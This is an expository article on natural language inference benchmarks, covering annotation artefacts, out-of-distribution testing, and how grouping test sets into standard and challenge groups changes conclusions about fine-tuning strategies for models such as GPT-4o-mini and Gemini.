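# Standard and challenge test sets in natural language inference: how the grouping affects conclusions about generalisation

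## Natural language inference and testing outside the training data

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. Computational linguists have worked on the task since the early 2000s, largely because choosing the right label seems to require understanding both texts.

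Much of the current work on NLI concerns generalisation, meaning whether a language model still picks the right labels on data unlike its training data. Researchers usually check this on several test sets. They often sort the sets into an easier "standard" group and a harder "challenge" group, average the scores within each group, and then compare training methods. How they sort the sets can determine which method scores best.

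### The task and its two main training sets

A well-known example comes from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave to their annotators. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", and each label has its own hypothesis:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
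- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The first hypothesis is true in any scene that fits the premise. The second may be true, but the premise does not specify whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. The third cannot be true while the dogs are running, assuming both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment.

The label for a pair of sentences can depend on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if the sentences describe one event and neutral if they describe two. Annotators need a rule for such cases, called the dataset's label convention. Two datasets with similar sentences can follow different conventions.

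The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds 570,152 sentence pairs. Its premises are photo captions. About 2,500 crowd workers read the captions without seeing the photos and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Other workers then relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five annotators agreed on the label for 98% of these.

Captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences, so SNLI rarely involves belief, time or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) addressed this with the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers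 the other five. Premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. Because the annotation instructions were very similar for both corpora, *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) treats the three labels as equivalent in both.

The two common ways to make a present-day language model do NLI are few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on labelled pairs and so changes its weights. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tried both on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. It labelled 85.02% of the SNLI test set correctly with three solved examples in the prompt, and 92.47% after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash went from 82.39% to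 92.61%.

If the job is to label more photo captions, fine-tuning clearly wins. It is less obvious what else those extra points represent.

### Annotation artefacts

The SNLI test set is in-distribution for a model trained on SNLI because the training and test data came from the same source through the same process. Any quirk of that process therefore appears in both, and a model that learns the quirk scores higher on the test set.

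Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured the extent of such quirks. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises it could not do inference, but it still got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. On MNLI it got 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, where the same guessing strategy gets about 35%.

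These clues, called annotation artefacts, came from the habits of people writing hypotheses quickly. Workers often wrote an entailment by making the premise vaguer, replacing a dog with an animal or a beach with "outdoors". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that everyone was asleep. Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. Some of these habits probably come from the dog example in the instructions, which calls the dogs animals, uses the word "outdoors" and adds the purpose of catching a stick.

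Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set by whether fastText had labelled each item correctly. The best of three strong NLI models of the day scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, with 93.4% on the items fastText got right and 72.7% on the rest. The "hard" remainder is not a clean measure of inference either, because removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves a set in which "no" is evidence against contradiction. An artefact is a problem with the mix of examples and does not make any single example wrong.

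The models behind these figures are now outdated, but the hypothesis-only check is still useful. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran it on ten NLI datasets and urged dataset builders to report it routinely. The check also applies to text written by language models. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models write hypotheses under the original SNLI instructions. A hypothesis-only classifier labelled between 86% and 96% of these correctly, compared with 72% on the human-written corpus. GPT-4's portion of the training data contained "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, and careful filtering may well reduce these biases, but the result is relevant to any training method that adds synthetic examples.

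### Tests outside the training data

The usual remedy is out-of-distribution (OOD) testing, which scores a model on data from a different source or process than its training data. Stacey and colleagues define robustness as performance on OOD test sets that the model has not seen. For commercial models, "not seen" can only mean not seen during fine-tuning, because the companies do not disclose their earlier training data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that this data may include some of the test sets.

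Shortcuts learned from one dataset can still work on data from another source. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiments, a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. By the usual definition, the 88% is a very good OOD result, even though the classifier never reads the premise.

Some researchers have therefore built challenge sets, which are test sets designed to make models fail. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) contrasts them with ordinary benchmarks, whose examples follow the natural frequency of words and constructions in text. Challenge sets give up that naturalness for control over what each item tests. An early example under that name, *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017), used a small number of sentences, each designed by hand to test one structural difference between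 English and French. In NLI, hypothesis-only models that do well on SNLI and MNLI do badly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019).

OOD scores give a different picture of fine-tuning from the SNLI scores above. Stacey and colleagues used eleven OOD test sets and divided them into Challenge-OOD, the six on which their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini baseline scored below 70%, and Standard-OOD, the other five. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

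| Model | SNLI | Standard-OOD | Challenge-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 85.02 | 83.03 | 64.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.47 | 79.63 | 59.62 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, few-shot | 82.39 | 79.15 | 76.85 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, fine-tuned | 92.61 | 81.38 | 65.90 |

After fine-tuning, both models improved on SNLI and did worse on the harder group. On the easier group, GPT-4o-mini did worse but Gemini improved, so whether fine-tuning hurts Gemini outside its training data depends on which group is used for testing.

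The cause is uncertain because the few-shot prompts also contained worked reasoning, while the fine-tuning did not train the models to write out reasoning before the label. The few-shot figures for GPT-4o-mini also come from a single run, whereas the fine-tuned figures are averages of five runs. The pattern does not hold in every setting. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules, and found that fine-tuning did better in-distribution for most models and that the two were nearly equal out of distribution. Stacey and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as limited and sometimes conflicting.

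### A new source or a harder inference

A low out-of-distribution (OOD) score can mean at least two things. The model may struggle with text from a new source, where the topics and style have changed but the kinds of inference are familiar, or with harder inferences, which can appear in any source, including the one it was trained on.

MNLI comes close to isolating the effect of a new source. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, then one of the best NLI models, on the five training genres. It scored 72.3% on the matched test set, which covers the same genres, and almost the same, 72.1%, on the mismatched set, which covers five unfamiliar ones. The same model trained and tested on SNLI scored 86.7%. The gap of about 14 points between SNLI and matched MNLI reflects MNLI's longer and more varied sentences, since the training data fitted the test data in both cases.

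A newer comparison shows the same pattern. Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on SNLI, and it scored 86.93% on matched MNLI and 87.24% on mismatched MNLI, a little over five points below its SNLI score. On the part of the SNLI test set that earlier researchers had classed as hard, it scored 67.98%. Subtracting the published scores gives a drop of about 24 points on the hard items, which still use photo captions. That is more than four times the drop on MNLI, which does not use captions.

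Part of that drop arises because those researchers picked the hard items by how models behaved on them during training. Hard items also tend to have doubtful labels. One of the researchers reviewed 50 SNLI training examples chosen because the fine-tuned model had got them wrong, and disagreed with the official label on 54%. Some items that look like difficult inferences are probably mislabelled, or are ones on which careful readers differ.

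A test set's difficulty also depends on what the model was trained on. ESIM scored 86.7% on the SNLI test set after training on SNLI, but only 60.7% after training on MNLI. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 10,000 MNLI pairs, scored 91.38% on the same test set. A researcher sorting test sets by score would have called SNLI hard or easy depending on which result they used, even though the test set was unchanged.

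Sets designed to be hard also vary widely in difficulty, because they are still classed as challenge sets after models stop failing on them. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models and recorded the best result on each challenge set among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy. The best accuracy was 49.6% on the last round of Adversarial NLI and 97.9% on Breaking NLI, where the model scored higher than on its own in-distribution test.

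Gupta and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation, where the test data come from different sources than the training data, from challenge sets. They ask authors to state which kind of shift they are targeting, because a challenge set may reveal little about an ordinary change of genre. This advice is not yet widely followed. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, found no real agreement on what kind of generalisation matters. A group of test sets labelled "challenge" may therefore contain unfamiliar sources, hard inferences, disputed labels, or a mix of these.

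### How one test set can change the winner

Suppose a researcher compares two training methods, X and Y, on four out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. A set counts as standard if a reference model scores above a cut-off on it, and as challenge otherwise. All the figures here are invented.

| Test set | Reference model | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 88 | 84 |
| B | 72 | 66 | 74 |
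| C | 57 | 60 | 56 |
| D | 56 | 58 | 58 |

With the cut-off at 70%, A and B are standard, and C and D are challenge:

- Standard: X = (88 + 66) / 2 = 77; Y = (84 + 74) / 2 = 79
- Challenge: X = (60 + 58) / 2 = 59; Y = (56 + 58) / 2 = 57

The researcher reports that Y is better on ordinary data and X on difficult data. With the cut-off at 75%, B joins the challenge group:

- Standard: X = 88; Y = 84
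- Challenge: X = (66 + 60 + 58) / 3 = 61.3; Y = (74 + 56 + 58) / 3 = 62.7

Now X is better on ordinary data and Y is better on difficult data, although the models and their scores are unchanged. Over all four sets together, the methods tie at 68.

Adding one test set can reverse the ranking if the group is small and the gap on that set is large. If method X leads by an average of m points across n sets, adding another set puts method Y ahead when Y's lead on that set exceeds n × m. In the first challenge group, n and m are both 2, so a lead of more than 4 points is enough, and Y leads by 8 on set B.

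Either cut-off is easy to defend, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one, but the contents of B might. If B consists of court judgments with quite simple inferences in unfamiliar legal prose, then Y wins in the second challenge group because it handles a new source better, and the group's name has misled any reader who takes the win as evidence of better reasoning.

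## The study that divided eleven test sets into standard and challenge groups

Stacey and colleagues report accuracy on every test set as well as the group averages, so readers can regroup the results, as in the invented example of methods X and Y. Their study appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They examine how customers can make a commercial language model more robust when they control only the training data.

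Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Cohere have let customers fine-tune some closed-source models by uploading labelled examples. Customers cannot see the model's weights or change how the training works, which rules out many earlier methods for improving robustness, such as giving less weight during training to examples that a hypothesis-only model already gets right. Other methods add large amounts of data. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples costs about $5, and Stacey and colleagues estimate that adding the extra datasets from earlier studies would raise this to between $55 and $550. They therefore kept the number of training examples at 10,000 and changed only which examples they used.

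### The models and the eleven test sets

The study covers GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Command R, though most experiments use GPT-4o-mini. The baseline for each model is the version fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI pairs with the provider's default settings. Stacey and colleagues ran each fine-tuning with five random seeds and averaged the results. They fine-tuned more than 200 models and tested each one on SNLI and the eleven OOD sets. They did not use any OOD data to choose settings.

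Challenge-OOD has six sets:

- Rounds 1, 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which count as three sets.
- COPA-NLI, on which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third.
- INLI-I, where the premise implies the hypothesis without stating it.
- WANLI, whose builders started from difficult training examples.

Standard-OOD has five:

- The matched and mismatched MNLI sets.
- FEVER-NLI, which comes from a fact-checking dataset.
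- SciTail, on school science.
- INLI-NLI, the rest of the dataset that contains INLI-I.

Stacey and colleagues defend their 70% cut-off by pointing out that the test sets on which the GPT-4o-mini baseline scores below it were hard by design or came from harder training examples. This supports the grouping more than the exact number. However, any cut-off between 65.98% and 71.21% would give the same groups for this baseline, since those are its highest score in the challenge group (on ANLI round 1) and its lowest in the standard group (on FEVER-NLI).

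The two INLI sets illustrate what the study counts as a harder inference. In one premise, whispers follow Mrs. Lopez down the street as she throws an empty chip bag onto her overgrown lawn. An INLI-NLI hypothesis is that the neighbours gossiped quietly about her neglect of the property. An INLI-I hypothesis is that they dislike the neglect. The correct label for both is entailment, but the premise never mentions dislike. The baseline scores 80.21% on INLI-NLI and 61.42% on INLI-I.

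The published version of the study kept the 70% rule and the same test sets in each group as the first version, *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025). It added the reasons for the split and a check that moved FEVER-NLI or INLI-I to the other group.

### How the fixed budget works

Each training strategy replaces part of the baseline's training data:

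1. Take the 10,000 SNLI pairs that trained the baseline.
2. For each of the three labels, choose 500 new examples, which is 5% of the training size.
3. Remove 500 randomly chosen old examples with the same label.
4. Fine-tune the model on the revised set of 10,000.

The strategy therefore changes 1,500 examples, or 15% of the data. The training set size and label balance stay the same, so a higher score cannot come from more data or more examples of one label.

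Changing the examples might by itself affect the scores, so Stacey and colleagues ran a control called Random Sampling, in which the new examples were random SNLI pairs. It averaged 59.51% on Challenge-OOD and 79.16% on Standard-OOD, close to the baseline's 59.62% and 79.63%.

### Selecting harder examples

Four of the strategies look for difficult examples in the part of SNLI that the baseline did not train on. To save money, the three that need a model's predictions search a smaller pool of candidates.

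Uncertainty Sampling uses the probabilities that the baseline gives to the three labels. If these are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the model is nearly certain. If they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is close to guessing. Entropy expresses this uncertainty as one number:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

With natural logarithms, these two invented cases have entropies of 0.11 and 1.08, and the maximum is 1.10, when all three labels are equally likely. The strategy selects the 500 highest-entropy examples for each label. Stacey and colleagues chose uncertain examples because a confident correct answer suggests an example is easy, while a confident wrong answer may mean the official label is a mistake. They could not test the strategy on Gemini or Command R, which do not provide the probabilities.

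Difficulty Score Sampling prompts the model, before any fine-tuning, to rate the difficulty of each labelled example from 1 to 10, then selects the examples with the highest ratings. Adding ratings for label correctness, with or without ratings for plausibility and fluency, did not improve on difficulty alone.

Misclassified Sampling takes examples that the baseline labels wrongly. If the pool has fewer than 500 of these for a label, the strategy replaces fewer examples.

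Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling makes new examples by joining three hypotheses written for the same premise. The joined hypothesis is a contradiction if any of the three is a contradiction. Otherwise, it is neutral if any is neutral, and an entailment if all three are entailments. For the premise about two dogs running through a field, joining "There are animals outdoors" to "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" gives a neutral hypothesis, and adding "The pets are sitting on a couch" makes it a contradiction. The rule can give the wrong label when two neutral hypotheses contradict each other, but it needs no model and no new annotation.

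Harder examples also tend to have less reliable labels. One of the authors read 50 examples from each of several strategies, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10, and noted each disagreement with the label:

| Source of examples | Mean difficulty | Disagreements with label |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI training data | 3.84 | 4% |
| Misclassified Sampling | 5.92 | 54% |
| Uncertainty Sampling | 5.26 | 24% |
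| Difficulty Score Sampling | 4.44 | 16% |
| Short & Simple Generation | 3.40 | 4% |
| Long & Complex Generation | 4.52 | 12% |

These are one reader's judgements on small samples, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that NLI labels can be highly subjective. Still, the disagreements in the table may explain why Misclassified Sampling did not work well. About a third of its examples also appear in the Uncertainty Sampling selection, which has fewer than half as many disagreements.

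### Generating new examples

The other four strategies replace human-written examples with synthetic ones. These are usually generated by the same model that is later fine-tuned, so no stronger model is involved. For Command R, which was slow to run, Stacey and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's examples instead.

Short & Simple Generation produces a one-sentence premise and a one-sentence hypothesis. The prompts cover 51 kinds of text, including a Shakespeare play, a medical procedure and orders on a submarine. These kinds of text were chosen because the OOD test sets do not contain them.

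In Long & Simple Generation, the model writes a premise of four sentences. Long & Complex Generation adds instructions on how the hypothesis should relate to the premise. In one contradiction prompt, the model has to pick two sentences from the premise, then write a sentence that contradicts one of them and mentions something related to the other without contradicting it. In one entailment prompt, it has to write a sentence that follows from two parts of the premise together. These instructions make it harder to find the label by matching words between the hypothesis and a single sentence of the premise.

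MNLI Domains Generation uses unlabelled text that an older GPT-3 model wrote for the five genres in MNLI's training data, and the newer model only labels it. The matched MNLI test set also contains these genres, so this strategy can show whether synthetic data works better when it covers the same genres as the test.

The model's labels are not always reliable, so Stacey and colleagues had it label each synthetic example eight times and kept the example only if all eight labels agreed. They call this "if in doubt, discard". For Long & Complex Generation, the filter raised the Challenge-OOD average from 58.61% to 60.87% but made little difference to the Standard-OOD average. For MNLI Domains Generation, it made little difference to either average.

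### Results on each test set

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, in per cent, for the baseline and three of the strategies.

| Test set | Group | Baseline | Uncertainty Sampling | Short & Simple | Long & Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | In-distribution | 92.47 | 92.80 | 92.47 | 92.26 |
| ANLI round 1 | Challenge | 65.98 | 67.42 | 68.88 | 69.34 |
| ANLI round 2 | Challenge | 58.10 | 58.60 | 58.14 | 60.28 |
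| ANLI round 3 | Challenge | 55.38 | 55.12 | 53.43 | 57.42 |
| COPA-NLI | Challenge | 56.20 | 63.68 | 56.28 | 55.90 |
| INLI-I | Challenge | 61.42 | 60.60 | 52.02 | 61.42 |
| WANLI | Challenge | 60.62 | 60.99 | 64.11 | 60.86 |
| **Challenge-OOD average** | | **59.62** | **61.07** | **58.81** | **60.87** |
| MNLI matched | Standard | 86.93 | 88.14 | 87.88 | 87.74 |
| MNLI mismatched | Standard | 87.24 | 88.24 | 88.66 | 88.07 |
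| FEVER-NLI | Standard | 71.21 | 71.57 | 73.48 | 72.85 |
| SciTail | Standard | 72.55 | 71.47 | 81.67 | 76.72 |
| INLI-NLI | Standard | 80.21 | 82.01 | 84.76 | 85.83 |
| **Standard-OOD average** | | **79.63** | **80.28** | **83.29** | **82.24** |

Each average gives every test set in the group equal weight, however many examples the set contains. The group averages for the other five strategies tested, not counting the random control, were:

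| Strategy | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified Sampling | 59.39 | 78.62 |
| Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling | 60.77 | 78.93 |
| Difficulty Score Sampling | 60.46 | 79.92 |
| MNLI Domains Generation | 58.90 | 83.20 |
| Long & Simple Generation | 58.43 | 82.46 |

In what follows, the changes on individual test sets are arithmetic on the published accuracies.

### The cost of fine-tuning

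The study starts from the finding that fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy over few-shot prompting by 7.45 points on SNLI but lowered its average accuracy by 5.13 points on Challenge-OOD and 3.40 on Standard-OOD. Accuracy fell on eight of the eleven OOD sets, with the largest drops on SciTail (12.07 points) and ANLI round 1 (11.02 points). It rose by about two points on each MNLI set and by less than one on INLI-I.

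Increasing the SNLI training data from 5,000 to 20,000 examples raised accuracy on SNLI from 92.18% to 92.78%, but accuracy fell from 80.95% to 79.18% on Standard-OOD and stayed at about 59.6% on Challenge-OOD.

The training strategies recover only some of the performance lost in fine-tuning. For GPT-4o-mini, Uncertainty Sampling has the best Challenge-OOD average of any strategy, at 61.07%, but this is 3.68 points below the few-shot score. On Standard-OOD, Short & Simple Generation reaches 83.29%, slightly above the few-shot score of 83.03%. A developer who cares mainly about difficult OOD data might therefore do better with few-shot prompting, although the few-shot prompts also contained worked reasoning.

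### Harder examples and the challenge group

Stacey and colleagues conclude that choosing harder training examples improves accuracy on challenging OOD sets but not on easier ones. Uncertainty Sampling raised the Challenge-OOD average by 1.45 points, Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling by 1.15 and Difficulty Score Sampling by 0.84. Their effects on Standard-OOD ranged from a loss of 0.70 to a gain of 0.65. None of these gains was statistically significant with five seeds, though the Challenge-OOD gain from Uncertainty Sampling became significant with 20. Much of that method's five-seed gain came from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose by 7.48 points.

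The conclusion also depends on how much of the training data the strategy replaces. At 5% per label, Uncertainty Sampling favours Challenge-OOD. At 10%, it lowers the Challenge-OOD average by 0.21 points and raises the Standard-OOD average by 1.48. At 15%, it raises Challenge-OOD by 0.59 points and Standard-OOD by 1.68. At both higher settings, the strategy looks better suited to standard data. Stacey and colleagues suggest that the larger replacements over-represent difficult examples.

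Something similar happens when the strategy uses only uncertain examples that the model labels correctly. Standard-OOD rises to 80.90%, but Challenge-OOD falls to 59.51%, just below the baseline. The authors attribute this to the remaining examples being less complex, which fits their broader account. But it also means that some of the useful examples are ones the model gets wrong, and those are more likely to be mislabelled.

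### Synthetic examples and the standard group

The gains from synthetic data were larger and more consistent. All four generation strategies raised accuracy on all five Standard-OOD sets, and the average gains, from 2.61 to 3.66 points, were statistically significant. The three strategies without the complex prompts lowered the Challenge-OOD average. For Short & Simple Generation, the loss came from INLI-I, where accuracy fell by 9.40 points, and ANLI round 3, where it fell by 1.95. Accuracy on WANLI and ANLI round 1 improved by about three points each, and barely changed on the other two sets.

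Stacey and colleagues attribute the losses to the simplicity of the synthetic examples. The results for Long & Complex Generation support this explanation. It raised the Challenge-OOD average by 1.25 points and the Standard-OOD average by 2.61, both statistically significant. Scores rose on nine of the eleven sets, stayed the same on INLI-I and fell by 0.30 points on COPA-NLI. The longer premises do not seem to explain the gains, because Long & Simple Generation has the lowest Challenge-OOD average of all the strategies.

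Results from a separate test within MNLI fit this explanation less well. Earlier researchers had divided the matched test set into hard, ambiguous and easy items. On the hard items, Short & Simple Generation raised accuracy from 59.27% to 64.42%, more than any other strategy in the study, while Long & Complex Generation reached only 60.06%. Stacey and colleagues describe the improvements on hard items as surprising. Simple synthetic data can evidently help with items that are hard by one measure while lowering the average on test sets that are hard by another.

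Matching the synthetic data to the test set's genres gave no extra benefit. MNLI Domains Generation scored 87.79% on matched MNLI, compared with 87.88% for Short & Simple Generation, which did not use those genres. The gains from synthetic data therefore probably did not come from familiarity with the test topics.

Results for the other two models support the conclusion about Standard-OOD more strongly than the one about Challenge-OOD. These are the averages in the published version:

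| Model and training data | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, baseline | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, Short & Simple | 64.40 | 83.63 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, Long & Complex | 68.72 | 83.53 |
| Command R, baseline | 59.48 | 82.51 |
| Command R, Short & Simple | 56.45 | 83.64 |
| Command R, Long & Complex | 58.24 | 83.78 |

Long & Complex Generation therefore improved both groups for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, but only the standard group for Command R.

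Some of the synthetic-data results also changed between versions of the study. In the first version, Stacey and colleagues reported a Challenge-OOD average of 59.91% for GPT-4o-mini with Long & Complex Generation, only 0.29 points above the baseline, and described the strategy as maintaining performance on that group. The change was larger for Gemini with Short & Simple Generation, whose Challenge-OOD average was above the baseline in the first version, at 69.84%, but below it in the published one, at 64.40%. The baseline scores are the same in both versions. The claim that complex synthetic data improves both groups therefore depends on the later results, although the gains on Standard-OOD appear in both versions.

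### Training on MNLI instead of SNLI

SNLI contains only photo captions, so a model trained on it may benefit from almost any other kind of text. Stacey and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 MNLI pairs. For these runs, they replaced the two MNLI sets in Standard-OOD with the SNLI development and test sets and left the other nine sets in their original groups.

| Strategy, with MNLI training data | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
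|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.76 | 85.60 |
| Uncertainty Sampling | 58.18 | 85.61 |
| Short & Simple Generation | 56.50 | 85.55 |
| Long & Complex Generation | 58.32 | 85.86 |

On Challenge-OOD, Uncertainty Sampling gained 1.42 points, almost the same as with SNLI training, and Long & Complex Generation gained 1.56 points. But the large benefit of synthetic data on Standard-OOD disappeared. The authors suggest that MNLI's five genres already provide the variety that synthetic data adds to SNLI.

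The SciTail results support that interpretation. With SNLI training, Short & Simple Generation raised SciTail accuracy from 72.55% to 81.67%, which accounts for about half of the strategy's total gain on Standard-OOD. The MNLI-trained baseline scored 85.58% without any synthetic data. Simple synthetic data may therefore improve accuracy on standard test sets mainly for models trained on a narrow source.

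### The comparison with encoder models

Much earlier research on NLI robustness used encoder models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are smaller, process the whole input at once and are usually fine-tuned to output a label. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Command R are autoregressive and generate text one token at a time. Stacey and colleagues trained three encoder models on the full SNLI training set of about 550,000 pairs and compared them with the larger models trained on 10,000 pairs.

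| Model | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.63 | 42.62 | 76.92 |
| DeBERTa-base | 92.64 | 41.99 | 76.32 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.13 | 48.42 | 79.52 |
| Command R | 91.14 | 59.48 | 82.51 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |

The study concludes that autoregressive models are much more robust than encoder models, and that encoder models are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. It acknowledges that the newer models are larger and had much more pre-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

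The first version also tested methods for making DeBERTa-large less reliant on shortcuts. Product of Experts performed best on Challenge-OOD. It trains the main model alongside a deliberately biased one so that the main model is less likely to learn the same shortcuts. Stacey and colleagues reported that it raised the Challenge-OOD average from 48.42% to 54.04%. Accuracy on INLI-I alone rose from 45.80% to 89.80%, while the average of the other five challenge sets, calculated from the published scores, fell from 48.95% to 46.89%.

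The case for replacing encoder models also depends heavily on the challenge group. GPT-4o-mini leads DeBERTa-large by 11.20 points on Challenge-OOD but by only 0.11 on Standard-OOD, so the two models would appear about equally robust if tested only on the five standard sets.

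## Recording what kind of shift each test set contains

The six challenge sets are grouped because of one model's scores, but their builders used very different methods, and a low score can have causes other than hard reasoning. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to record how each set was built before grouping the sets.

The record for each test set should cover where the premises come from, who or what wrote the hypotheses, how long the premises are, which labels the set uses, and how reliable those labels are. It should also include the chance level, which here means the score a model would get by always giving the set's most common label.

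| Test set | Premises | Hypotheses | Premise length | Labels and chance level | Label quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | Five genres, including fiction and travel guides | Crowd workers wrote one per label | 22 words on average | Three; about 35% | A single annotator matches the official label about 89% of the time |
| MNLI mismatched | Five other genres, including fundraising letters | As above | As above | As above | As above |
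| FEVER-NLI | Wikipedia sentences | Claims written for fact-checking | One or more sentences | Three; about 33% | Kappa 0.68 for the claims; the retrieved evidence can be incomplete |
| SciTail | Sentences from the web | Exam questions and their correct answers, reworded as statements | Usually one sentence | Entailment and neutral; about 60% | Depends on how much support annotators required |
| INLI-NLI | Social scenes and short dialogues | Gemini-Pro | One to three sentences | Three; 33% | Most annotators chose the official label on 90–96% of items, depending on type |
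| INLI-I | As above | Gemini-Pro | As above | Entailment only; 100% | The same measure gives 94% |
| ANLI round 1 | Wikipedia | Workers trying to fool BERT | 250–600 characters | Three; 33% | An expert questioned 4% |
| ANLI round 2 | Wikipedia | Workers trying to fool RoBERTa | 250–600 characters | Three; 33% | An expert questioned 3% |
| ANLI round 3 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides | Workers trying to fool a stronger RoBERTa | Passages, some longer | Three; 33% | An expert questioned 3% |
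| WANLI | GPT-3, imitating MNLI examples | GPT-3, with human revision | Usually one sentence | Three; about 48% | Kappa 0.60 |
| COPA-NLI | Short everyday events | A template comparing two causes or effects | One short sentence | Entailment and non-entailment; 50% | People solve nearly all the original COPA items |

Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

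Similar scores can mean different things because chance levels differ between test sets. The GPT-4o-mini baseline scores 58.10% on ANLI round 2, 60.62% on WANLI and 61.42% on INLI-I, but a model that always gave the most common label would score about 33%, 48% and 100% respectively. Any rule for deciding which sets are hard has to account for these chance levels.

The number of labels also matters. Three-way labelling dates back at least to the FraCaS test suite of 1996 and became standard with the fourth Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, according to *Reverse-engineering NLI* (2026). SciTail and COPA-NLI have only two labels, but a model trained on SNLI can still answer "contradiction". Researchers have to decide whether that answer counts as correct when the official label is "neutral" or "non-entailment", and they should record their decision.

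Topic alone does not separate the study's two groups, because both include test sets with premises from Wikipedia: FEVER-NLI in the standard group and the first two rounds of ANLI in the challenge group.

### New topics and genres

In the simplest kind of shift, the text is unfamiliar but the task stays the same. In one MNLI mismatched example, the premise is a thank-you to a donor whose contribution helped a school provide a good education. The hypothesis, that the contribution did not help the students, contradicts the premise. Fundraising letters do not resemble the photo captions used as premises in SNLI, but this inference is no harder than many in that dataset.

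All ten MNLI genres are new to a model trained on SNLI, so the matched and mismatched sets test the same kind of shift. If the model was trained on MNLI, only the mismatched set contains new genres.

SciTail also has a new source, but it differs from SNLI in other ways. Its builders turned science exam questions and their correct answers into statements, then searched the web for sentences that might support them. In one example from Stacey and colleagues, the premise is an instruction to students to estimate the pH of some unknown substances, and the hypothesis is that a pH above 7 indicates a base. The hypothesis is true, but the correct label is neutral because the premise does not support it. A model that relies on chemistry facts from its training would get this wrong. In SNLI, general knowledge rarely settles whether a hypothesis is true, because the hypotheses describe particular scenes.

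### Examples collected to fool a model

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) gave crowd workers a passage and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in round 1 and ten in later rounds. Other people checked the examples the model got wrong, and only confirmed mistakes went into the test sets.

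In round 1, the workers tried to fool BERT-Large, an encoder model trained on SNLI and MNLI. It scored 0% on the round 1 test set by design. In rounds 2 and 3, the workers tried to fool groups of RoBERTa models trained on more data, including examples from the earlier rounds.

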